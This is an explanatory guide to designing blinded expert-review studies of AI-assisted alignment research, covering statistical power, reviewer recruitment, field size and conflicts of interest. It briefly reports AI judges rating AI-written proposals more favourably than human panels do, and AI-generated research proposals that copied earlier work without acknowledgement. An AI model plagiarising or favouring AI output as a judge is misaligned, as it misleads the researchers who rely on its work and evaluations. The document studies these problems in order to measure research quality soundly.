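# Recruiting Expert Reviewers and Reaching Statistical Power in a Small Research Field: Blinded Comparisons of AI-Assisted and Unassisted Alignment Research

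## How a blinded comparison of research quality works

A blinded comparison of research quality is an experiment in which experts rate pieces of research without knowing how each was produced. Researchers can use it to learn whether a way of working, such as writing with the help of an AI model, makes the results better or worse. Such comparisons are particularly relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because a leading plan for the field is to hand more and more of its research to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). The plan only makes sense if the agents' work is good, so someone has to judge its quality.

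### Why experts have to do the judging

Some alignment research can be evaluated without expert reviewers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and scored the methods on benchmarks. They used the same benchmarks to score 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. On all seven failures that the humans had offered ideas for, the best AI method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try roughly 150 methods and the humans could not revise theirs.

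Much other alignment work has no scorer of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success (proving a theorem, say), from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. They argue that alignment has more than its share of fuzzy tasks. Developers can measure a model's capability directly, but nobody can safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm to see what it does. Alignment researchers instead measure proxies and argue about what the results show, and it takes judgement to decide whether those arguments are sound.

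Research quality is hard to check even in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent's explanations with those that human researchers had published for six earlier analyses, and found that the published explanations were not always reliable. One earlier paper had judged a component of a small language model to be a "previous-token head", meaning a part that looks back at the word (or word fragment) just before. When Haklay and colleagues ran that component on 150 fresh passages, it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases.

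An AI model could do the judging far more cheaply, but there are signs that AI judges favour AI work, which would distort the difference the comparison is meant to measure. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), a human panel preferred the human-written proposal in five of eight projects, while AI reviewers preferred the AI-written proposal in all eight. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in student research proposals rated from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 scored AI-assisted proposals 0.18 points higher than unassisted ones, a statistically significant difference, while human reviewers scored them only 0.04 points higher. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direct test of whether the model favoured AI-assisted work more than the humans did was not significant.

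The human panel can still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement is systematically flawed on the hardest fuzzy tasks, and that AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes people are least likely to catch. A blinded comparison measures what experts think of the work, and for conceptual alignment research there is often no better measure.

### The parts of a study

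Suppose a team wants to know whether AI assistance improves short interpretability reports. The team writes a set of research questions and recruits authors to answer them. Each report is an output, and its condition is how the author produced it, here AI-assisted or unassisted. Reviewers then score each output, often from 1 to 10, on qualities such as novelty or soundness, using a rating form that explains what the numbers mean. The result is the mean rating of the AI-assisted outputs minus the mean rating of the unassisted ones.

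The team should randomly assign authors to work with or without AI assistance. If authors choose for themselves, those most eager to use AI may also be the strongest researchers, and their skill will look like an effect of the AI. Random assignment balances such differences on average, including those nobody thought of, which is why *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, treats it as the preferred method.

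The research questions should also be matched across conditions. In the student study, 35 teams each wrote a proposal and a revision, producing 36 AI-assisted and 34 unassisted documents across 20 research questions. Only one question was addressed in both conditions. Differences in question difficulty could therefore look like a benefit of AI or hide a real one, and Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat their comparison as causal.

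### Some statistical vocabulary

The standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are. It is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. Ratings of 4, 5 and 6 have a standard deviation of 1, and ratings of 3, 5 and 7 have a standard deviation of 2.

The effect size is the difference in mean rating between conditions, divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. If AI-assisted reports average 5.9 and unassisted ones 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.8, the effect size is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, warn that these labels depend on the field. In medical education, comparisons between two active ways of teaching often yield only 0.1 to 0.3.

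By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant when a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the conditions did not truly differ. A p-value of 0.03, for example, means that with no real difference, about three studies in a hundred would still show a gap at least this large. A non-significant result does not show that two conditions are equal. In the student study, the human reviewers' scores differed by 0.04 points between conditions, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.31 to +0.40. On a five-point scale, that range is wide enough that AI assistance could have helped noticeably, or hurt.

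Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a difference of a stated size exists. If the true effect size is 0.5 and a study has 80% power to detect it, eight out of ten repetitions would find it. According to Naqvi and colleagues, this requires 63 participants per group, while an effect size of 0.2 requires about 393. The same calculation can start from the sample size and give the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference a study would detect with 80% power at the 5% level. With 63 ratings per condition and a standard deviation of 1.8, it is about 0.9 points.

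That figure is valid only if the ratings are independent. Four reviewers' ratings of the same weak report are not four independent pieces of evidence about AI assistance, just as results from twenty pupils in one classroom are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about a teaching method.

Author blinding prevents reviewers from knowing who produced an output, so the file carries no names, affiliations or acknowledgements. Condition blinding prevents them from knowing whether the author used AI, so nothing in the file can reveal, for example, that a model drafted the methods section. Either can fail without the other, since a reviewer may recognise a colleague's favourite problem and still not know whether AI helped. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, blinding matters most when the outcome is subjective, such as pain, and is unlikely to matter for an outcome like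 death. Ratings of research quality are also largely subjective, so blinding is important for them.

### A worked example: Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024)

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is a good study to learn the design from. It covered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, so the scores don't measure current systems, but the method is much less dated.

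The outputs were written proposals for research projects, with 49 in each of three conditions. Expert researchers wrote the first set. An AI agent produced the second by retrieving related papers, generating 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removing duplicates, which left only about 5%, and ranking the rest. For the third, the paper's first author picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand. Seventeen ideas appeared in both AI sets. The third condition is the closest to AI-assisted research, though the human only selected ideas.

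Si and colleagues took several steps to make the conditions comparable. They fixed seven topics, including safety, factuality and coding. Each human writer chose one, and the agent then produced an idea on the same topic, so neither side could gain by picking more fashionable subjects. The writers and the agent filled in the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan. An AI model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style to hide cues about who or what had written them.

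The research team advertised for participants on a Slack channel with 1,426 NLP researchers, on the Slack channels of individual research groups, on X, and in the chat app of the NAACL 2024 conference. At the conference, they also handed out cards and wore T-shirts with a sign-up link. Participants had to be in the United States and to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. The team recruited 49 writers and 79 reviewers, for a total of 104 people, since 24 did both jobs. Most of the reviewers were PhD students or postdocs.

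Each reviewer chose two preferred topics and how many ideas to review, from two to seven. Si and colleagues then assigned ideas at random within those topics, but gave every reviewer at least one human and one AI idea and avoided giving anyone an idea from their own institution. Each idea got two to four reviews, for a total of 298. Reviewers earned $25 per review and took 32 minutes on average. Writers earned $300 per idea, plus a $1,000 bonus for each of the five ideas that reviewers scored highest. At those rates, the ideas and reviews cost about $27,000.

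The main result in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* was that reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. On a ten-point scale, human ideas averaged 4.84, the agent's own top picks 5.64 and the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. The standard deviation of single ratings was close to 1.8, so the agent's lead of 0.80 points is an effect size of about 0.45. The lead remained significant in three different analyses. Human ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility (6.61 against 6.34 for the agent's picks), but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. Reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

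Two things complicate the novelty result. First, the human writers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed their submission at about the top 43% of their past ideas. Second, what reviewers find depends on what they look for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume plagiarism and search for it in 50 AI-generated research documents, most of them produced with Si and colleagues' own code. The experts found clear copying or heavy unacknowledged borrowing in 24%, which the source papers' authors confirmed. These included two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. Gupta and Pruthi did not search human proposals in the same way, so there is no comparable human rate. Still, a reviewer with half an hour and no reason for suspicion can easily mistake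 an unfamiliar old idea for a new one.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

A proposal can also sound good and then fail when someone carries it out. To test for this, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) recruited researchers to turn ideas from the first study into finished projects. Participants named the topics they preferred and then received an idea at random, without learning whether a person or the AI had produced it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could adjust details such as datasets but not the core method. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, after an average of 103 hours' work each. They completed 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. A panel of 58 reviewers, also blind to the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, for $50 each.

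Mean scores for the same 43 ideas, before and after, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. It is less certain that the finished AI projects were worse than the human ones. If every review counts as a separate data point, the human projects score significantly higher on everything in the table except novelty. If each project counts once, which is the safer way to treat several reviews of the same paper,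 none of the final differences is significant. Si and colleagues concede that they lacked the statistical power to settle the question.

The drop in scores gave a clear answer when the final scores did not. Si and colleagues' explanation is that subtracting each idea's earlier score removes the variation in quality between ideas. That can only be part of the reason, since they also found that early and late scores were mostly weakly correlated, and subtracting a weakly correlated score removes little noise. A simpler reason is that the difference in drops adds the AI ideas' early lead to their later deficit. For the overall score, this gives a difference of 1.35 points (0.79 plus 0.56), which is much easier to detect than 0.56 alone.

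The written reviews suggest what went wrong. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work and scored it accordingly. Reviewers of finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing baselines, weak metrics and heavy computing requirements. One AI proposal had excited reviewers with its plan to have native speakers rate a model's output. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper marked the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but even without those six, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

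All the ideas concerned prompting methods, chosen because they are cheap to test, and results might differ for other kinds of research. But in any study that asks experts to rate AI-assisted proposals, the ratings may not carry over to the finished research, and checking whether they do is expensive. At the stated rates, paying people to carry out and review these 43 ideas cost about $120,000, excluding computing. That is more than four times the cost of the original study, which covered three times as many ideas.

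## Who is qualified to review alignment research, and how many such people there are

Si and colleagues could advertise to well over a thousand natural language processing researchers to find their 79 reviewers. Technical AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, had only about 600 full-time workers in September 2025. Reviewers for a study of alignment outputs have to come from one part of that field, have no close ties to the authors, and be willing to give up several hours.

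### What a qualified reviewer can do

A qualified reviewer knows the subfield well enough to tell a new result from an old one, can check the argument or experiment, and can judge whether the result matters for alignment. Many capable people can do only one or two of these.

For each paper accepted to ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, the organisers asked one reviewer to write a public summary of the paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal run partly by the same people, has reprinted three of these summaries.

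One of the papers proved that certain very wide neural networks behave like random functions before training, and proposed using them to study a conjecture about the limits of interpretability. The reviewer, who knew the existing theory of random networks, described the theorem as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. A reader who could follow the proof and cared about the conjecture, but didn't know that theory, might easily have taken the theorem for a breakthrough.

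Another paper, by Demski, concerned updateless decision theory, a proposal for how an agent should make choices. It gave conditions under which an agent that follows the theory would never prefer to rewrite itself. A mathematician with no background in alignment could check the proofs, but would probably mark the paper down because they are not very surprising. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned readers about this, but thought the more significant contribution was a definition of a "fair" decision problem, which could help researchers compare decision theories. A reviewer can only give credit for that definition if they know why alignment researchers want to compare decision theories.

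A reviewer can know a subfield well, have good judgement about what matters, and still be unable to check a result. Haklay and colleagues caught the mislabelled "previous-token head" only because they ran it on new text. An interpretability expert who only read the original paper would have had little chance of noticing the error. Besides skill, checking empirical work takes code, computing power and time, which a reviewer with only a PDF and half an hour does not have.

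Good reviewers admit what they cannot judge. Rif A. Saurous, who summarised an ODYSSEY paper on scaling laws, explained the model and how its solution was derived, then wrote that it was unclear what the model implied in practice and how far to believe it. A single score from 1 to 10 would not show which parts the reviewer could judge, so a rating form should ask about novelty, soundness and importance separately, and let reviewers tick "cannot judge" for each.

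The Alignment Journal's acceptance standards divide the reviewer's job in a similar way. A paper must be correct, insightful (it has to advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems) and valuable. To meet the value standard, it should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. Reviewers can't judge this without knowing what alignment researchers are currently stuck on.

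### Using credentials to screen reviewers

Study teams rarely test these abilities directly and instead ask for credentials. Si and colleagues required one paper at a major AI venue. In their study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues had more specific requirements for the 28 humans who competed against the AI agents. Each needed at least a year of technical AI safety work and a paper on one of the alignment failures in the study. They averaged 2.5 years of experience. These participants wrote ideas rather than rating them, but the same criteria would be a reasonable starting point for choosing reviewers.

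A paper on sycophancy is good evidence that its author knows the sycophancy literature, weaker evidence that they can find flaws in other people's experiments, and very little evidence that they can judge what matters. Chen and colleagues did not need reviewers to judge what matters, because they used benchmarks to determine which ideas were best. A second expert vetted each human submission, but only for technical soundness, clarity, completeness and grounding in the cited work.

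The researchers came through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert labour for AI development and had already screened them for safety experience and checked their identities. Each person chose the failure they felt most confident about. Three of the ten failures received no ideas, and the other seven received about four each. Chen and colleagues concede that these may not have been the strongest alignment researchers, because people at leading AI companies may have more incentive, resources and time to develop good ideas.

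A review panel drawn from such a pool would have the same weakness. Raising the experience requirement to, say, five years would address it, but would also exclude most candidates because the field is so young.

### How many people work in the field

The figure of 600 is the sum of estimates for about 70 organisations, each an educated guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. It counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. About 500 more people worked on AI governance, policy and advocacy, but few of them could review a technical paper.

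Adding up the organisations by their main topic gives a rough breakdown:

| Main topic of the organisation | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | about 120 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | about 100 |
| Safety of large language models | about 80 |
| AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm) | 11 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents and their goals) | 8 |
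| Mixed or miscellaneous | about 200 |

The remaining organisations work on smaller topics such as AI security and multi-agent systems. The breakdown by topic is much cruder than the total because each organisation is listed under only one topic. All 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, and all 50 listed for the UK's AI Security Institute count as evaluators, whatever they actually work on. Ten of the 11 people listed under AI control work at Redwood Research. Other organisations also do control research, but their staff are listed under other topics.

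The total has errors in both directions. It misses academics who do safety research without calling it that, and it leaves out many Chinese groups. It counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a researcher there puts the number nearer 18. It also includes nearly 50 people at training programmes and shared offices, some of whom presumably organise research rather than do it. One organisation appeared twice in the first version of the list, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The undercount is probably larger than the overcount, but nobody has measured either.

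As of spring 2026, there was no reliable newer headcount. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly 760 by December 2026. Training programmes also expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026, but most of these fellows are beginners, and the field is short of experienced researchers. The people study organisers would most like as reviewers are also the ones employers want as research managers and fellows want as mentors.

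### From 600 researchers to a panel of nine

A team might want to compare AI-assisted and unassisted reports in one subfield. The size of its review panel is the number of researchers in the field, multiplied by the share who work in the subfield, the share of that group with no conflict of interest, and the share of the remaining researchers who agree to review. The shares below are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works.

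- 10% of the 600 researchers work in the subfield, which leaves 60.
- 60% of those have no conflict of interest with the authors, which leaves 36.
- 25% of those accept the invitation, which leaves 9.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the result as follows:

| Assumption | Starting value | Panel with a lower value | Panel with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the field | 600 | 6 (if 400) | 18 (if 1,200) |
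| Share in the subfield | 10% | 4.5 (if 5%) | 18 (if 20%) |
| Share without conflicts | 60% | 4.5 (if 30%) | 12 (if 80%) |
| Share who accept | 25% | 3.6 (if 10%) | 18 (if 50%) |

The expected panel ranges from less than one person, if every assumption takes its lower value, to 96, if every assumption takes its higher value. So nine is not a forecast for any particular study, and a team should replace these shares with its own numbers as early as it can. Listing every eligible person in the subfield takes a day or two and removes two of the guesses. Inviting ten of those people gives a rough first estimate of the third.

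The shares also depend on each other. People in a small subfield are more likely to have worked together, so when the share in the subfield is low, the share without conflicts tends to be low too. In AI control, an extreme case, the 2025 list would leave a study of reports by Redwood staff with one eligible reviewer outside Redwood. The list exaggerates the problem, but a team that picks a narrow topic should still expect to lose more than 40% of its candidates to conflicts.

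Authors and reviewers come from the same pool. If 12 of the 36 eligible people write the reports, only 24 can review them, and if 25% of those accept, the panel drops to six. Letting people both write and review, as Si and colleagues did, helps as long as nobody rates their own work.

Nine people doing seven reviews each, the most that Si and colleagues allowed, would produce 63 reviews, enough to give 21 outputs three reviews apiece. A study with 40 outputs would need 120 reviews, or about 13 per person. At 32 minutes per review, each person would spend roughly seven hours on short proposals, and considerably more on finished papers.

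A team has the most control over two of the four numbers, acceptance and topic. To raise acceptance, it can ask for less time, pay more, or approach people personally. It can also widen the topic, for example from one interpretability technique to interpretability as a whole, although each reviewer will then know less about the average report.

### How alignment venues find reviewers

Journals and conferences face the same shortage of qualified reviewers. ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment, drew about 120 people in 2024 and afterwards tried to publish some of their papers. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, report that the organisers gave each person who submitted a paper two others to review, picked at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also struggled to apply a consistent standard, and took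 more than eight months to publish nine papers. They were happy with the overall quality of the papers but did not measure the quality of the reviews.

Randomly assigning reviewers does less harm in an experiment than at a journal in one respect, because badly matched reviewers are assigned to AI-assisted and unassisted outputs alike, so on average the mismatch favours neither. It still adds noise, since a reviewer who cannot follow a paper has to guess at its score, and a panel of nine provides very few ratings to average that noise out.

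Riedel has defended imperfect review when the alternative is no review. This is sensible for a journal, because a reviewer who is unsure about half of a paper can say so in writing and readers can take that into account. In an experiment that collects only numerical scores, the reviewer can't record that doubt, but the unreliable score still counts toward the results.

The Alignment Journal chooses reviewers more carefully. Its eight senior editors usually recruit a specialist "action editor" to lead the review of each paper. Authors can suggest reviewers, but under the journal's pre-launch policy, editors typically invite no more than one of an author's suggestions. The journal also lists papers publicly while they are under review so that any researcher can volunteer, and the editors assess volunteers' expertise as they would anyone else's. The editors have experimented with using language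 models to find suitable reviewers, and report promising results but no numbers. They also look for reviewers in neighbouring disciplines.

*The Alignment Journal* opened to submissions from everyone in October 2026, after a period of taking only invited papers (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). The only recruitment figures on its home page are for four papers that were under review shortly after the opening. They needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Two of the papers, both heavily mathematical, had none. A literature review had the most, with two of the three it needed. These figures do not show how often people agree to review, because the page does not give the number of people the editors had asked or how long they had been looking.

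The journal's experience will also be more informative about some subfields than others. It normally rejects interpretability findings that make no formal claim, evaluations without a theoretical or conceptual advance, and papers that only present a benchmark. Interpretability and evaluations are the two largest specialities in the 2025 headcount, so the journal is recruiting mostly for theoretical work, where reviewers are scarcest. Reviewers might be easier to recruit for a study of interpretability reports.

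Copying the journal's call for volunteers could bias an experiment. People volunteer for papers that appeal to them, so if AI-assisted abstracts sound more exciting, they may attract more enthusiastic reviewers. The difference in scores would then partly reflect which reviewers chose which papers. A study can still recruit volunteers publicly and avoid this problem by assigning outputs at random within each reviewer's preferred topics, as Si and colleagues did.

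On October 29, 2026, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced that it was replacing its single yearly deadline with year-round submissions. Its editors said that assigning every reviewer at once had led them to choose people for their availability and not necessarily for their expertise. A study that sends out all its outputs in the same week risks the same problem. It could instead send them out over several months and wait for the right reviewers, as long as each batch contains equal numbers of AI-assisted and unassisted outputs. Otherwise, a change in the panel over time could look like an effect of AI.

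### How much better matching can help

Astronomy has good data on matching reviewers to proposals. ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, uses distributed review, in which the scientists who apply for observing time review one another's proposals. In 2021 and 2022, it assigned proposals by looking for shared keywords. *Optimizing Proposal Assignments in the Distributed Peer Review System* (Corvillon, Carpenter and Shah) describes the system that replaced this in 2023. Software represents each proposal and each reviewer's past proposals as mixtures of topics, then calculates how similar they are. A second program assigns the proposals, giving priority to those that are hardest to match.

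With the new system, the share of reviewers who described themselves as experts on their assigned proposals rose from 45% to 65%, and the share who described themselves as non-experts fell from 10% to 5%. The observatory's staff had spent three to five days correcting assignments by hand, and that work almost disappeared.

The comparison is between different years, so something else could have changed too, but a 20-point jump in the first year of a new system is hard to attribute to anything but the system. A more serious limitation is that Corvillon and colleagues measured reviewers' own sense of their expertise, and did not show that their ratings became more accurate. Having written on similar topics is also evidence only of subfield knowledge, and an astronomer who has written about distant galaxies may still be bad at spotting a flawed observing plan.

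Alignment teams could easily borrow the method by comparing outputs with reviewers' past papers, but they would probably gain less from it. ALMA had 1,098 reviewers in 2023, more than the estimated size of the whole technical AI safety field, so a better-matched reviewer was nearly always available. With nine reviewers and three needed for each output, a third of the panel reads each output, which leaves little room to improve the matching. Even ALMA could not get the share of self-described experts above about two thirds that year.

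### Whether experts from adjacent fields do as well

If matching cannot fix a shortage of reviewers, recruiting outsiders might. Specialists in machine learning, statistics, mathematics and decision theory far outnumber alignment researchers, and most have never worked with the authors. If they judged alignment research as well as insiders do, the reduction from 600 to nine would hardly matter.

Experts from outside alignment are probably as good as alignment researchers, or better, at checking whether the work is correct. Noticing that an experiment lacks a control group takes no knowledge of alignment, and a professional mathematician is more likely than most alignment researchers to find a gap in a long proof. Many outputs are also ordinary machine learning experiments with an unusual motivation, and a machine learning researcher can tell if a new training method beats a fair baseline,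 whether the aim was to reduce deception or to improve translation.

There is more reason for doubt about importance. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel report that some academics find alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers think academic research is slow and incremental and avoids the hard problems. The two organisers see a good deal of truth in both complaints. People with such different tastes will probably score the same report differently.

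That could bias the comparison as well as add noise. AI assistance may make a report look more academic, with fuller citations and tidier notation. If academics outside the field reward this more than alignment researchers do, a panel of outsiders could find a benefit from AI that a panel of alignment researchers would not. This is speculation, but it could be tested by having both groups rate the same outputs blind. None of the alignment venues discussed here has published such a test, so there is little evidence that outsiders judge importance just as well.

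In the meantime, a team can use outsiders to rate the soundness of proofs. If it identifies 300 mathematicians in a neighbouring field, 90% have no conflict of interest, and 5% of those accept, it would gain about 13 reviewers. These percentages are again assumptions, and the acceptance rate is set low because outsiders have less reason to care. The team would then have 22 people to rate the soundness of proofs, but still only nine to rate how much the results matter for alignment.

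Whether outside reviewers are enough depends on the outputs being reviewed. If the question is whether AI assistance leads to more errors in proofs or data analysis, outsiders can do most of the reviewing. For conceptual work like Demski's, where the main contribution is a definition, they can settle only the easier part of the question.

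## Conflicts of interest when most experts know one another

The hypothetical panel of nine drew on 36 candidates because 24 of the 60 researchers in the subfield had conflicts of interest with the authors. Whether a team has to exclude all 24 depends on what the conflicts are. Someone who used to write papers with one of the authors may rate that author too kindly, but a shareholder in the company behind the AI model may rate every AI-assisted output too kindly, which is much worse for a study of AI assistance.

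### Which conflicts bias the comparison

The Association for Information Systems (AIS, 2026) defines a conflict of interest in research as an influence that competes with objective reporting and evaluation. It distinguishes actual conflicts, which affect the person who has them, from perceived conflicts, which observers believe the person has. Both matter for an experiment, but a team should first ask whether the conflict changes the results of the two conditions by different amounts.

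Suppose reviewers add *b* points, on average, when they have a tie to the author. If such ties affect a share *p*ᴬ of the ratings of AI-assisted outputs and *p*ᵁ of the ratings of unassisted ones, the measured difference between the two conditions shifts by *b* × (*p*ᴬ − *p*ᵁ). Randomly assigning authors to conditions makes the two shares equal on average, so the expected shift is zero, but in a small study the shares can still differ by chance. For example, if reviewers add half a point for friends, and friends wrote 30% of the AI-assisted outputs they rated but only 10% of the unassisted ones, the measured difference shifts 0.1 points in favour of AI assistance.

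An employee of the company that makes the model has a reason to score AI-assisted outputs higher than the others. If three of nine reviewers work there, do a third of the reviewing and add 0.6 points to AI-assisted work, the measured difference between conditions shifts by 0.2 points in favor of AI assistance, no matter how the team assigned authors to conditions. Blinding reviewers to condition protects against this only as long as the employees can't guess which outputs had AI help.

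| Conflict | Likely effect on ratings | Does it bias the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Higher scores for particular authors | Only if their outputs fall unevenly between conditions |
| Shared employer | Higher scores for particular authors | As above, unless the employer makes the model |
| Shared funder | Higher scores for particular authors | As above, unless the funder has a stake in the answer |
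| Rivalry | Lower scores for particular authors | Only if their outputs fall unevenly between conditions |
| Commitment to a research agenda | Higher scores for work on that agenda | If AI help changes what authors work on, or the agenda concerns AI research itself |
| Taking part in the study as an author | Lower scores for competitors | Quite possibly, since authors know their own condition |
| Financial stake in the model | Higher scores for AI-assisted work | Yes |

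*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) analysed reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. Scores on a scale from 1 to 4 were about 0.11 points higher for each step closer the reviewer was to the authors in the co-author network, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Even among reviewers with little reason to do the authors favours, distant ones gave higher scores than very distant ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues attribute much of this to schools of thought. Researchers who are close in the network tend to agree about what good work looks like, so some of the apparent favouritism reflects sincere judgement.

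Rivalry is harder to find because no database lists it. The Review of Finance's *Conflict of Interest Policy* asks referees to declare whether a paper competes with research by them, their students, their colleagues or their co-authors. The Journal of Consumer Research's *Conflict of Interest Policy and Recommended Governance Norms for JCR* (2024) lists rivals alongside friends and family members. Both journals rely on people to disclose rivalries, and a study of alignment research would too.

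A reviewer's own research agenda could bias their judgments in either direction. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 abstracts, in which academic selection committees favoured candidates whose research resembled their own, regardless of the quality of the candidates' publications. But *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more flaws. Either effect is mostly harmless if both conditions cover the same topics in the same way. It becomes a problem if, say, AI assistance leads researchers to run more experiments and prove fewer theorems, and most of the panel are theorists.

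A reviewer can also be committed to a view about AI's role in research. Someone who has argued publicly that AI agents will soon automate alignment research, or that they never will, has a reputational stake in how every AI-assisted output is judged, even without a financial one.

In Si and colleagues' first study, 24 people both wrote and reviewed ideas, and the writers of the best-scoring ideas earned bonuses. Those 24 people stood to gain slightly from marking down other people's ideas. If only human ideas competed for the bonuses, this incentive favoured the AI condition. There's no sign that anyone acted on it, but a team can remove the incentive by paying writers a flat fee or having people outside the study award the bonuses.

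### The trade-off between bias and knowledge

The argument for tolerating some conflicts is that people who work close to an author's ideas are likely to favour them, but also know the most about them and so are best at telling strong work from weak. Excluding these people loses their knowledge along with their bias. If these premises hold, exclusion improves the ratings only when the bias does more harm than the knowledge does good, and that has to be measured.

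In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li measured reviewers' expertise and bias at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. She linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

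Li measured the quality of each application by the papers that came out of it and the citations they received. She could do this even for rejected applications, because researchers often applied with nearly finished work and published it anyway. She found the papers by matching their titles and abstracts to the titles of the applications, and counted only those that appeared too early for the grant money to have influenced them.

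Good scientists get cited more, so the related applicants may simply have been better. Each committee had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary members, who had similar qualifications but less influence. To account for differences in quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that such applicants were of statistically similar quality. If those cited by more permanent members did better, the likely reason was those members' influence.

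Li could then separate bias from expertise, because they affect different applicants. A biased reviewer helps related applicants whether they are good or bad. A knowledgeable reviewer helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones. Li found both effects:

- Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality.
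- Committees were better at picking out strong applications when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area. The correlation she used to measure this was over 50% higher.

Reviewers' knowledge of related applicants improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Li estimated that if committees had treated related applicants like unrelated ones, the quality of NIH-funded research, measured by later citations and publications, would have fallen by 2 to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), states in its abstract only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

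This is the best evidence on the question, but it supports leniency only toward mild ties, such as having cited someone, which is a much weaker tie than having shared an office. Citations are also an imperfect way to detect bias, since researchers in a fashionable subfield can both award one another grants and cite one another.

When the NIH reviews grants, it wants to fund the best projects, so better information can make up for a little favouritism. An experiment has to estimate the difference between two averages. If favouritism toward particular authors is balanced across conditions, it only adds noise, and a knowledgeable reviewer may remove more noise than the favouritism adds. But favouritism toward one condition biases the estimate, and reviewers' expertise cannot cancel that bias.

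### The case for strict exclusion

Whether to exclude the company's employees depends partly on how the bias they might add compares with the noise their ratings would remove. Suppose again that three of the nine reviewers work for the company whose model the study used. Excluding them cuts the study from 63 ratings to 42. With a standard deviation of 1.8, and treating ratings as independent for simplicity, the typical error from noise rises from about 0.45 points to 0.56. Since noise and bias combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, excluding the three reduces the total error only if they would have shifted the result by more than about 0.32 points. That would require them to add nearly a full point to every AI-assisted output they rated.

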